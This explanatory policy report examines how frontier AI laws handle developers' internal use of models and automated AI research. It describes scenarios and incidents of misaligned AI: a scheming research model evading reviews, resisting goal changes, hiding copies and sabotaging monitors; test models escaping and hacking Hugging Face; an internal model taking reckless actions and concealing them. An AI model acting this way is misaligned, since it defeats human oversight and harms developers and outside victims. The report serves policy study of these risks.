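# Internal deployment and automated AI research: criticisms of frontier AI law and the replies

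## What is internal deployment, and which laws are in dispute?

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. The European Union's broader AI Act includes rules for such models, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal laws. Many of the duties begin when a company offers a model to outsiders. California, for example, requires the developer to publish a report on the model at that point. Internal deployment is a company's own use of its models, often before anyone outside has seen them and sometimes in versions it never sells. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much internal deployment the laws cover, and the question matters most when a company uses its models to build the next ones.

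### Where internal deployment begins and ends

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses almost the same definition. External deployment means making a system available to anyone else, whether the public or a single paying customer such as a bank. Development comes before either, while engineers are still building the system and nobody relies on it yet.

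Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Engineers spend some weeks testing it and correcting its faults, which is development. Then the research staff start using it to write code for the company's next model, launch training runs, review the results and suggest what to try next. The model is now in internal deployment, even though customers have no access to it. The company has announced nothing and may not have decided whether to sell it.

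Nobody has found a clear line between development and internal deployment. When the research model launches a training run, it does work for the company, but engineers may also learn from the run where the model fails and use that to improve it. Kwon and Casper attribute the difficulty to the same activity being both operational use and continued development. Internal deployment may also have no clear start date, unlike a release, because research staff may come to rely on the model gradually.

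The line between development and internal deployment matters in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Models under test are arguably still in development, so a rule that covered only internal deployment in the strict sense could have missed them.

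### How internal systems differ from released ones

A model is the trained network, and a system is the network plus the prompts, databases and other parts around it. Stix and colleagues use roughly this distinction. A company can build two very different systems on one model. For customers, it trains the system to refuse harmful requests, filters its content and limits what users may do with it. Employees often get a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. This version is useful for safety testing, because a team that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon learns little from one that refuses to answer. Access is also limited to known employees on computers the company controls, which reduces the risk.

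The larger difference is in what the system can access. Kwon and Casper list permissions that customers never receive: reading the company's private code, writing experimental code, launching training runs, and working with other internal AI systems. Some staff can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before any request, or change the model's connections to other tools. An employee could make the system cause harm this way, either deliberately or by writing a bad prompt. The research model needs most of these permissions to do its work. It can change code that later models will depend on, so an undetected fault may pass into the next model and the one after.

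Internal deployment nearly eliminates misuse by strangers, the danger that refusals and filters mostly address. But it increases the damage that one malicious employee, or a model acting against its instructions, could do before anyone stopped it.

Customers, independent researchers, journalists and rivals can all find problems with a released model, but only the company's staff can examine an internal one. What they find reaches the outside world only if the company discloses it, an employee speaks up or a law compels a report. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Outsiders may well notice if an internal system breaks into another company's computers, but no regulator would want to find out that way. The shortage of outside evidence also weakens the critics' case. Stix and colleagues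 conceded in 2025 that they had no public evidence either way on whether companies run their internal systems with little scrutiny.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of designing, training and testing further AI systems. The research model does this, and so, in a small way, does a tool that finishes an engineer's line of code. The most extreme form is what many writers call recursive self-improvement. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and eleven others, Ziosi (2026) uses the phrase for the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development, possibly causing an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in capability.

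Research acceleration, as distinct from automation, is how much using AI in AI research speeds up AI progress. A company could automate much of its research without speeding up progress much if experiments still had to wait for computing power or for a person to decide which were worth running.

By the end of 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. In 2024 Google was using AI to generate a little over a quarter of its new code, which Stix and colleagues cite as an early sign of this shift. Kwon and Casper, writing about a year after Stix and colleagues, quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the share at about 90 percent. Amodei has also described Claude, Anthropic's model, as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set the company the goals of building an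 automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

These figures should be treated with caution because they come from the companies themselves, which have products to sell and investors to impress. The share of code a model writes is also a rough measure of the share of research it does, since a model can write nine lines in ten while people still choose the research questions. Still, there is little doubt that AI is doing more of the work, and companies have a clear motive to automate it. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have. A company that automates their work gains on its rivals, and may then have reason to keep its best system to itself.

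### Four laws and a bill

The three state laws follow a single template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows. They cover developers that train models above a threshold of computing power, and put further duties on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage severe risks. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

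The EU's regime is wider. It covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, to show that they comply. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is still only a bill. As of December 2026 the position is this:

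| Law | Status | Dates | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force | Enacted 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet in force | Amendments signed 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues for penalties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
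| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues for penalties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU: AI Act with Code of Practice | In force | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
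| US: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Department of Energy | At least $1 million per day of violation (a minimum, not a cap), plus a ban on deploying a non-compliant system |

California's law penalizes large developers on only four grounds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer can incur a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. Since the company writes the framework, it largely decides what counts as a departure from it. Only the Attorney General can sue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover it.

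New York and Illinois have copied this arrangement with higher sums for repeat violations. Both also require large developers to file a statement giving their identity, owners and contact details, and charge them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The New York law lets the new office write further rules, including reporting requirements, so the law could expand without another vote (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity. The amendments brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

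The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and failing to do so is itself a ground for a penalty. No other US jurisdiction required this when Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as "large", a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU ceiling is at least fifteen times as high for the same company and rises with its turnover. The Commission has been able to apply it since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. State penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up, but a company would have to commit a great many violations for the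 total to be significant.

The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and would bar developers from deploying a system unless they comply. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, far more than under the state laws. Kwon and Casper consider the ban weak because the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not threaten a company that plans to use its system only internally. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

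Even the enacted laws may change. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies SB 53 covers. OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach. The act had not covered that breach. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, calls this omission a mistake. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers call the act a critical first step, and list the fuller automation of AI research among the problems California has yet to deal with.

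State AI laws also face opposition from the White House, which set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge them in court and in March 2026 asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them, according to the CSIS study. Though sceptical of regulation, John Bailey defends mandatory transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). He considers it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

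Critics make four complaints about how these laws treat internal deployment. First, the most capable systems may never be released, so duties that begin at release would never apply to them. Second, accelerating research triggers no duties, so a company whose models doubled the speed of its research would not have to report it, run tests or pause because of it. Third, the state laws' definitions mention loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's or user's control and they cannot readily regain it, but no provision specifies what a developer must do about it. Fourth, oversight depends on insiders, because regulators learn about internal systems mainly from the companies' own summaries and from employees willing to come forward.

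Defenders of the present rules reply that the rules already suffice, since the state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and the EU Act can apply to systems that a provider puts into service for itself. They also argue that internal use is too sensitive to regulate closely, because detailed disclosure could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and strict rules could hold back legitimate research.

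## How did AI use inside developers become a legal concern, 2024 to 2026?

In 2024 most work on frontier model safety went into testing models before release. Voluntary frontier AI frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, centred on these tests. Outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, the UK's AI safety institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, also centred their work on them. People mostly worried about what users might do with a model, and users had no access to it before release.

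Legislation was more mixed. California's SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a "kill switch", and would have let the Attorney General sue when a model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Much of the argument over the bill concerned released models: critics feared that a duty to shut a model down after release would deter developers from publishing their models for anyone to use. But President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, had required companies to report on their largest training runs before any release. Stix and colleagues also found that several bills in Congress, including the VET AI Act of 2024, counted a company as a "deployer" if it ran an AI system for its own use. Those bills never passed, and their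 definitions covered AI systems in general, without singling out a frontier company's use of its best model.

### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three ways a model could do harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, or the model could pursue goals that nobody had given it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. The third could happen even during training. Testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late for the other two dangers if staff have already been using the model for months.

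Theft is also the hardest of these dangers to remove. A company can end misuse by customers or staff by cutting off their access to the model, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as they exist, even if nobody is using the model.

METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure their weights before building stronger models, and monitor what models did on company systems. It also asked them to publish their policies and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. METR still considered testing before release necessary. It conceded that disclosure can weaken security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. The essay cited no case of an unreleased model hurting anyone.

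### Apollo's loss-of-control scenario

Three months later, Stix and colleagues published the Apollo report. They examined two dangers in detail, loss of control and the concentration of power, and largely set aside theft and rogue employees.

The loss-of-control scenario begins when a company uses its best model for AI research. The model helps build a better one, which replaces it, and the cycle repeats. Staff have less and less time to examine each new model before the company uses it, because stopping to check would lose the company some of its lead. Outsiders cannot see the improvement, so governments cannot prepare for it.

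The report roughly calculates how fast this could go. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year, so a developer needed only a third as much computing power to reach the same performance twelve months later. Suppose automated researchers raised the yearly gain to ninefold. The square root of nine is three, so the company would make a year's progress at the old rate in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling of speed. At triple the speed, the yearly gain would be 27-fold and a year's progress would take four months, so their example is milder than they make it sound. But it also assumes that the speed-up lasts even if the company lacks the computing power to run every experiment its automated researchers propose.

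Speed would make oversight hard even with well-behaved models. The scenario gets worse if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the report's hypothetical example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it larger projects, more computing power and more freedom. Then ethics reviews hold up its experiments, legal questions slow it down, and some people try to change its goal. Getting round these obstacles produces results sooner, and because the company rewards results, the model does it more and more often. It also learns to gather resources and resist changes to its goal, since both are useful for almost any long task.

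By this stage the model is helping to train its successors and may have access to the monitoring systems meant to catch it. It could hide copies of itself, alter those systems, or sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be running at the company and its partners, and the staff may have no way to regain control.

Evidence supported parts of this story in 2025. Researchers had seen models scheme in controlled tests, though not competently, and nobody had a reliable way to prevent it. Other parts were conjecture, especially the idea that a model could deceive a company's staff for months while they were looking for deception.

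### Power gained out of sight

In the report's scenario of concentrated power, the danger comes from people, and no model has to misbehave. The scenario starts from the same cycle of models improving models. If the gains come from better software alone, the company does not need to order more chips or build another data centre, which are the signs outsiders usually use to judge a company's progress. It could become far more capable than its rivals without anyone outside knowing.

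The company would then have a workforce it could copy and run day and night. It could beat ordinary businesses in almost any market it entered. Employees would lose bargaining power as the company needed fewer of them, and regulators would struggle to keep up with how fast its AI systems made decisions. In time the company might match a state in intelligence analysis or cyberattack without answering to voters.

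Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which this could damage a democracy. A government might come to rely on the company's systems for critical work, and whoever controlled them would gradually gain power. Or somebody might take power deliberately. For example, an executive and a few trusted researchers might be the only people with unrestricted access to the newest model. They may begin with harmless projects and slide into using it for their own ends, such as manipulating public opinion. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk. With AI, a small group could do without most of them. It could build hidden loyalties into military systems or hack automated ones, and disrupt the response before anyone organised resistance.

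The paper presents this as a hypothetical, and it depends heavily on the claim that software alone can drive very rapid progress. If the company also needs far more computing power, it will have to buy so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders will almost certainly notice.

Both scenarios are more worrying if companies stop releasing their best models, which Stix and colleagues thought might happen. They imagined a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and thought the income from selling access to a model could look small compared with that gain. Selling the model would also give rivals the same advantage. If the first company to reach human-level AI could take most of the market, it would have reason to hide even news of its progress. Safe Superintelligence had already announced that its first product would be a superintelligence, so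 it would presumably keep any earlier model internal. Stix and colleagues also warned that companies have less reason to make internal systems safe, because customers don't see the failures.

### From national security to statute

In August, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) recast internal AI use as a problem of American national security. Delaney and Acharya argued that released models are already months old, so a country that wants to lead by stealing a model has to steal an internal one. They doubted that the companies could prevent this. The research organisation RAND rates AI developers' security on a scale from level one, which is enough to deter hobby hackers, to level five, which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two.

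Security lapses had already exposed AI developers' internal work to outsiders. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident involved stolen weights. Delaney and Acharya worried about sabotage as well as theft, since an intruder who corrupted a model used to train others might corrupt those models too.

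Delaney and Acharya thought that competition would hinder companies from protecting their models against theft, even though companies have an obvious interest in doing so. Level-five security would cost more than any single company could afford, and strict controls would slow its research. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software, would help rivals just as much. They therefore wanted the government to require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they used and protected them. They also proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models voluntarily submitted before release, start testing earlier.

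By then, rules had begun to cover internal use. The EU's Code of Practice covered it from July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 on 29 September. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that under the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers must plan how to manage the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. SB 53 made some of METR's and Apollo's earlier recommendations a legal duty for large developers, but it did not give California the power to stop a company from using a model internally.

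### The Mythos Preview decision

Early in 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually detailed account of how a company starts using a powerful model internally. Claude Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own infrastructure. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff, much as METR had urged a year earlier. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

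Anthropic staff soon relied heavily on Claude Mythos Preview. According to its system card, they often gave it more access and checked on it less frequently than they had with earlier models. It usually behaved well, but on rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes seemed to conceal what they had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the review's day of testing had missed it. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, but higher than for its previous models.

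On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, to use in repairing software. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. No law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and the company noted that its own safety policy did not require it either.

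Just Security called Anthropic's choice to restrict the release of Mythos reasonable but objected that a company had made it alone, and that another company might choose differently or publish its model's weights for anyone to copy. Regulators could not yet enforce the EU's rules on such models, and the rules did not specify how far a company must reduce a risk. California and New York required disclosure but could not halt a deployment. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions.

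The Just Security article mainly proposed letting regulators pause a model before its release. They would step in only when a developer wanted to make the model broadly available, not during training, testing or refinement, so Anthropic could still have used Mythos internally for six weeks without asking for permission. The article also suggested licensing the largest training runs, which would have involved the government much earlier. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the "Mythos moment", addressed internal models directly and argued that companies' security had fallen behind what those models could do.

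### Do the best systems stay inside?

Public evidence on how long companies keep models to themselves comes from a handful of cases.

| Model | Time between internal and outside use | What is known about the delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About six months | OpenAI spent the time on testing and refinement | Stix and colleagues |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | More than a year, from late 2022 to early 2024 | OpenAI was cautious and used the prototype for safety research | Stix and colleagues |
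| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | Months, as expected in August 2025 | No reason given | Delaney and Acharya |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks, and then only for selected partners | Anthropic feared cyberattacks | Anthropic |

An Anthropic employee also said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* puts the usual delay before release at months, while a 2026 summary on the page for IAPS's *Scaling Securely* puts it at weeks. The delay may have shortened, but both estimates are general descriptions rather than measurements.

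The cases show that companies regularly have better models than the public does, but not that they hoard models to get ahead in research. Where the reason for a delayed release is known, it is mostly caution, and the delay ended. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview was the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld from all public use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June, about fifteen weeks after its staff started using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Vetted organisations can buy the Mythos version, and other customers get Fable, whose safeguards block or limit some work in cybersecurity and biology.

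Companies have a commercial reason to sell their models. The cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion in 2025, while answering one more query costs very little, so a company that keeps a finished model to itself gives up income that could pay for the next one. Stix and colleagues may still be right that the research advantage will one day be worth more than that income. So far, companies have mostly used their models internally and sold them as well.

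Governments can also keep a model off the market. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved the move. By October the Trump administration was using an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in practice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a growing pattern of companies limiting releases on security grounds. If approvals become slow, models could be used only internally for longer, even though their developers want to sell them.

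The evidence is biased towards the sceptics' view. Outsiders usually learn of a delay when a company announces the model, so the table would omit any system that a company built for itself and never mentioned. Google's internal coding assistant, trained on the company's own code, shows that companies do build systems for their own use, though not that these are more capable than the ones on sale. A short delay can also matter more when research is faster. At the ninefold yearly rate in Apollo's example, a model kept internal for three months would be as far ahead of the public as one kept internal for six months at the old rate. The prediction that the best systems will never be released is still an inference from companies' incentives.

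### The call for rules behind closed doors

By the autumn of 2026, the case for regulation no longer depended on that prediction, because unreleased models had attacked outside computers during tests that summer, most famously at Hugging Face. The harm to the victims was the same whether or not the developers planned to sell the models later.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, addressed the problem in two briefs. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, called on 29 September for the government to examine the systemic failures, with the aim of meaningful regulation. Six days later Toh, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. METR had made much the same point in January 2025,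 but Toh was writing after real attacks had occurred.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, quoted Toh with approval on 7 October and called for rules on development itself. They cited a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments had gone wrong. They wrote that better containment might have prevented the summer's attacks, but that no company can guarantee containment will hold a sufficiently capable model. They also did not expect any one company to slow down while its rivals pressed ahead. The kind of rules they want would apply while engineers were still testing a model, before internal deployment in the strict sense had begun.

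## Why do rules built on product safety fit risks inside developers badly?

Product-safety law mostly doesn't regulate product development. A company that makes electric heaters can build as many faulty prototypes as it likes, as long as it doesn't sell them. Before selling a heater, it has to check that the design meets the legal safety requirements and declare that it does. If a heater later burns down somebody's house, regulators can order a recall and the owner can sue.

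The EU has regulated many goods roughly this way since 1985. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 laws in the system, most of them written for a particular type of product. The manufacturer is responsible for the assessment and often does it without outside help. It then attaches a CE mark, which allows it to sell the product throughout the EU. The assessments apply to imports but not to exports, so a German factory could export heaters that it could not legally sell in the EU.

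The European Commission drafted the AI Act on this pattern. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasts it with drug regulation, where a public authority does the assessment. The provider of what the Act calls a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess it before sale, monitor it afterwards and assess it again after a "substantial modification". The rules on general-purpose models were added later and do not involve a CE mark, and neither do the American state laws.

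### Three assumptions about products

Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI laws inherited three assumptions from product regulation: development and deployment happen at different times, the danger comes from use outside the company, and a company's duties should begin when its product enters the market. These assumptions fit products such as heaters well enough, but they don't fit a model that helps its developer do research.

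An AI company may put a model to work while still developing it, whereas a heater company does not use a half-finished heater to design the next one. The boundaries of such a system are also hard to define, because it can work through other models and alter their code. Kwon and Casper point out that no single checkpoint would catch the combined risk. A reviewer could read every exchange between staff and the research model and still miss a fault the model had put into a tool that another model would use a month later.

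The assumption about outside use affects how the AI Act classifies systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets out which legal duties apply to common types of AI agent (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement). An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and faces the full set of duties, because it affects people's chances of getting a job. An agent that writes, tests and deploys code mainly faces transparency duties, plus cybersecurity law if the code ends up in certain products, even though it is much closer to what an AI company uses for research. However, the Act separately regulates the most capable models, whatever job they do.

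Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal systems help determine which products it will sell later and how soon. The public therefore has an interest in those systems even if every model on the market is safe.

The third assumption, about market entry, only partly fits the American laws. California and New York define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and the duty to publish a report on a new model begins then. But SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and both states require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. The product assumption therefore mainly affects what a company must tell the public, and when. Kwon and Casper infer from the structure of the laws that they inherited their assumptions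 from product safety rules. The AI Act's history supports this inference for the EU, but for California and New York they show only that the laws resemble product safety rules.

### A system that changes every day

Kwon and Casper criticize the laws for "static compliance", meaning that they assess a system at particular points and assume it stays much the same in between. Companies have a reason to keep released models stable, because customers build software on them and complain if a model suddenly behaves differently, so companies sell distinct versions. But staff can change an internal system whenever they like. They might train it further on the company's own code, which would make it better at navigating the company's computers. They might connect it to other models, and the group might behave in ways that none of the models did alone. Or they might make many copies and adapt each to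 a different job, leaving the adapted copies unassessed.

In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then changes it every day in February, through further training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be far more capable than it was in January. But if each day's change is immaterial under the company's own criteria, the company never has to disclose any of the changes.

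Suppose, for example, that the company counts a change as material if it raises the system's score on a test of research skill by at least 5 percent. Every day in February, an adjustment raises the score by 1 percent. No adjustment counts as material, but after 28 days the score has risen by about 32 percent (1.01^28 ≈ 1.32). If the company had instead compared each day's system with the one it assessed in January, the change would have become material on 5 February. If it had reassessed the system then, and again each time the score rose at least 5 percent above that of the last assessed version, it would have needed five assessments that month.

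Whether a change triggers an assessment therefore depends on which earlier version the company compares the system with. Comparing it with the previous day's version never triggers an assessment, but comparing it with the last assessed version does so more than once a week, which would be a heavy burden if each assessment took several days. Permissions can build up in the same way. Staff might let the system read the company's code one week, edit it the next and launch training runs the week after. Each permission looks like a small step from the one before, but together they would allow the system to interfere with its successor.

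The example is hypothetical, and Kwon and Casper do not document a company that avoided disclosure this way. The biggest gains in ability also tend to come with a new model, which a company could hardly call a minor change.

Released products can raise the same problem. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints meant to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The system's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a different one and needs a new assessment.

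Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it has the same function and the same requirements, and meets those requirements to the same degree. The hospital's system would probably fail this test, unless the provider had specified the changes in advance. The test is clear, but so strict that a model that improved every day could count as a new system every day. The clinicians, who did not work for the provider, could at least see that something had changed, whereas an internal system has no outside users to notice a change.

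Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. But an internal research system would probably not count as high-risk, so this conclusion mostly affects products.

### Reassessment by event or by date

The EU mainly relies on events to prompt a new assessment, and the American states mainly rely on fixed dates, though both use some of each.

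The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to run quick tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which might be dates, stages of development, amounts of computing power or new permissions. Each company chooses its trigger points and justifies them in its framework. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, and another if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its case for considering the risks acceptable. Further training, extra tools, a new use for the model or a near miss can all provide such grounds.

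Kwon and Casper worry that a company could still consider each change in isolation. The wording supports this worry less than they suggest, because it requires the company to ask whether its existing case for the model still holds, and the case it made in January might well no longer hold by March. A company that had looked only at one day's change at a time would struggle to defend itself. But the company itself judges whether its case holds, and the EU's AI Office would be unlikely to discover a bad judgement about a model that nobody outside the company had used.

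The Code is also stricter about changes that reach customers. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before offering the new version on the market, but if the change stays inside the company, it only has to update its report within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of a reason to update it. The Code sets some fixed dates, including a report every six months, but the six-month report is required only for a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip it if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will go on the market within a month.

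California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. They must also review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days. New York's law will require much the same. The company in the example would have to send a summary by about the end of March, whatever it thought of February's changes. But the summary describes the company's own assessments, so if the company had not tested the system again since January, the summary might describe an outdated version.

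Between summaries, each company largely follows its own criteria. Its framework must explain how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure, but the definition can be loose. The federal bill would be slower still, because it relies on assessment before release and annual updates to Congress.

Fixed dates prevent a company from avoiding a deadline by deciding that nothing important has changed. But they also require staff time when nothing has changed, and three months is a long wait if a system is changing every day. A rule based on events could work faster, but only if someone outside the company could check its judgement.

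### Laws that begin before any sale

Some industries must answer to regulators long before they sell anything. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear sites with real-time access to monitoring data. They also cite drug trials, in which companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans and results before and during testing.

Rules on dangerous pathogens begin earlier still. Stix and colleagues describe how an American laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus. It must submit plans for security, biological safety and accidents, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. The laboratory must also accept government inspections, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). These duties apply even if the laboratory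 only does research and never intends to sell anything.

Other rules depend on the scale of the activity. A manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical with a few customers must tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much it will make and how many people it will expose, and show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. If it makes only small quantities for research, it doesn't need this approval, but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the chemical, including its own employees. An AI law could likewise impose light duties while a few engineers test a model and heavier ones once hundreds of staff rely on it.

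Nuclear law also offers a partial answer to the problem of daily changes. Owners often alter equipment and procedures, and the NRC does not approve every alteration. The federal rule, published in the US government's online eCFR, requires a licence amendment before any change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident already covered by the plant's safety report would occur. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC May I?* explains that this is one of eight criteria, and that an owner can proceed without approval only if the change meets none of them.

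The owner answers these questions itself, much as an AI company judges its own changes, but the government wrote the questions. According to inspection guidance from the NRC (2001), the owner must also keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval, and report on these changes at least once every 24 months. An inspector can read the evaluations and disagree. Under a similar rule, the AI company in the example would have a written reason for each of its 28 changes, and a regulator could assess their combined effect. Small increases in risk could in principle still accumulate under the nuclear rule, because owners compare each change with a safety report that they keep updating.

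The numerical limits in nuclear regulation would be harder to copy. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper arguing that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe before building them, cites an NRC rule that a reactor may raise cancer rates among people living nearby by no more than 0.1 percent. Engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model will deceive its developers or escape from a test. Without them, neither an AI company nor a regulator could show whether the company had met such a limit.

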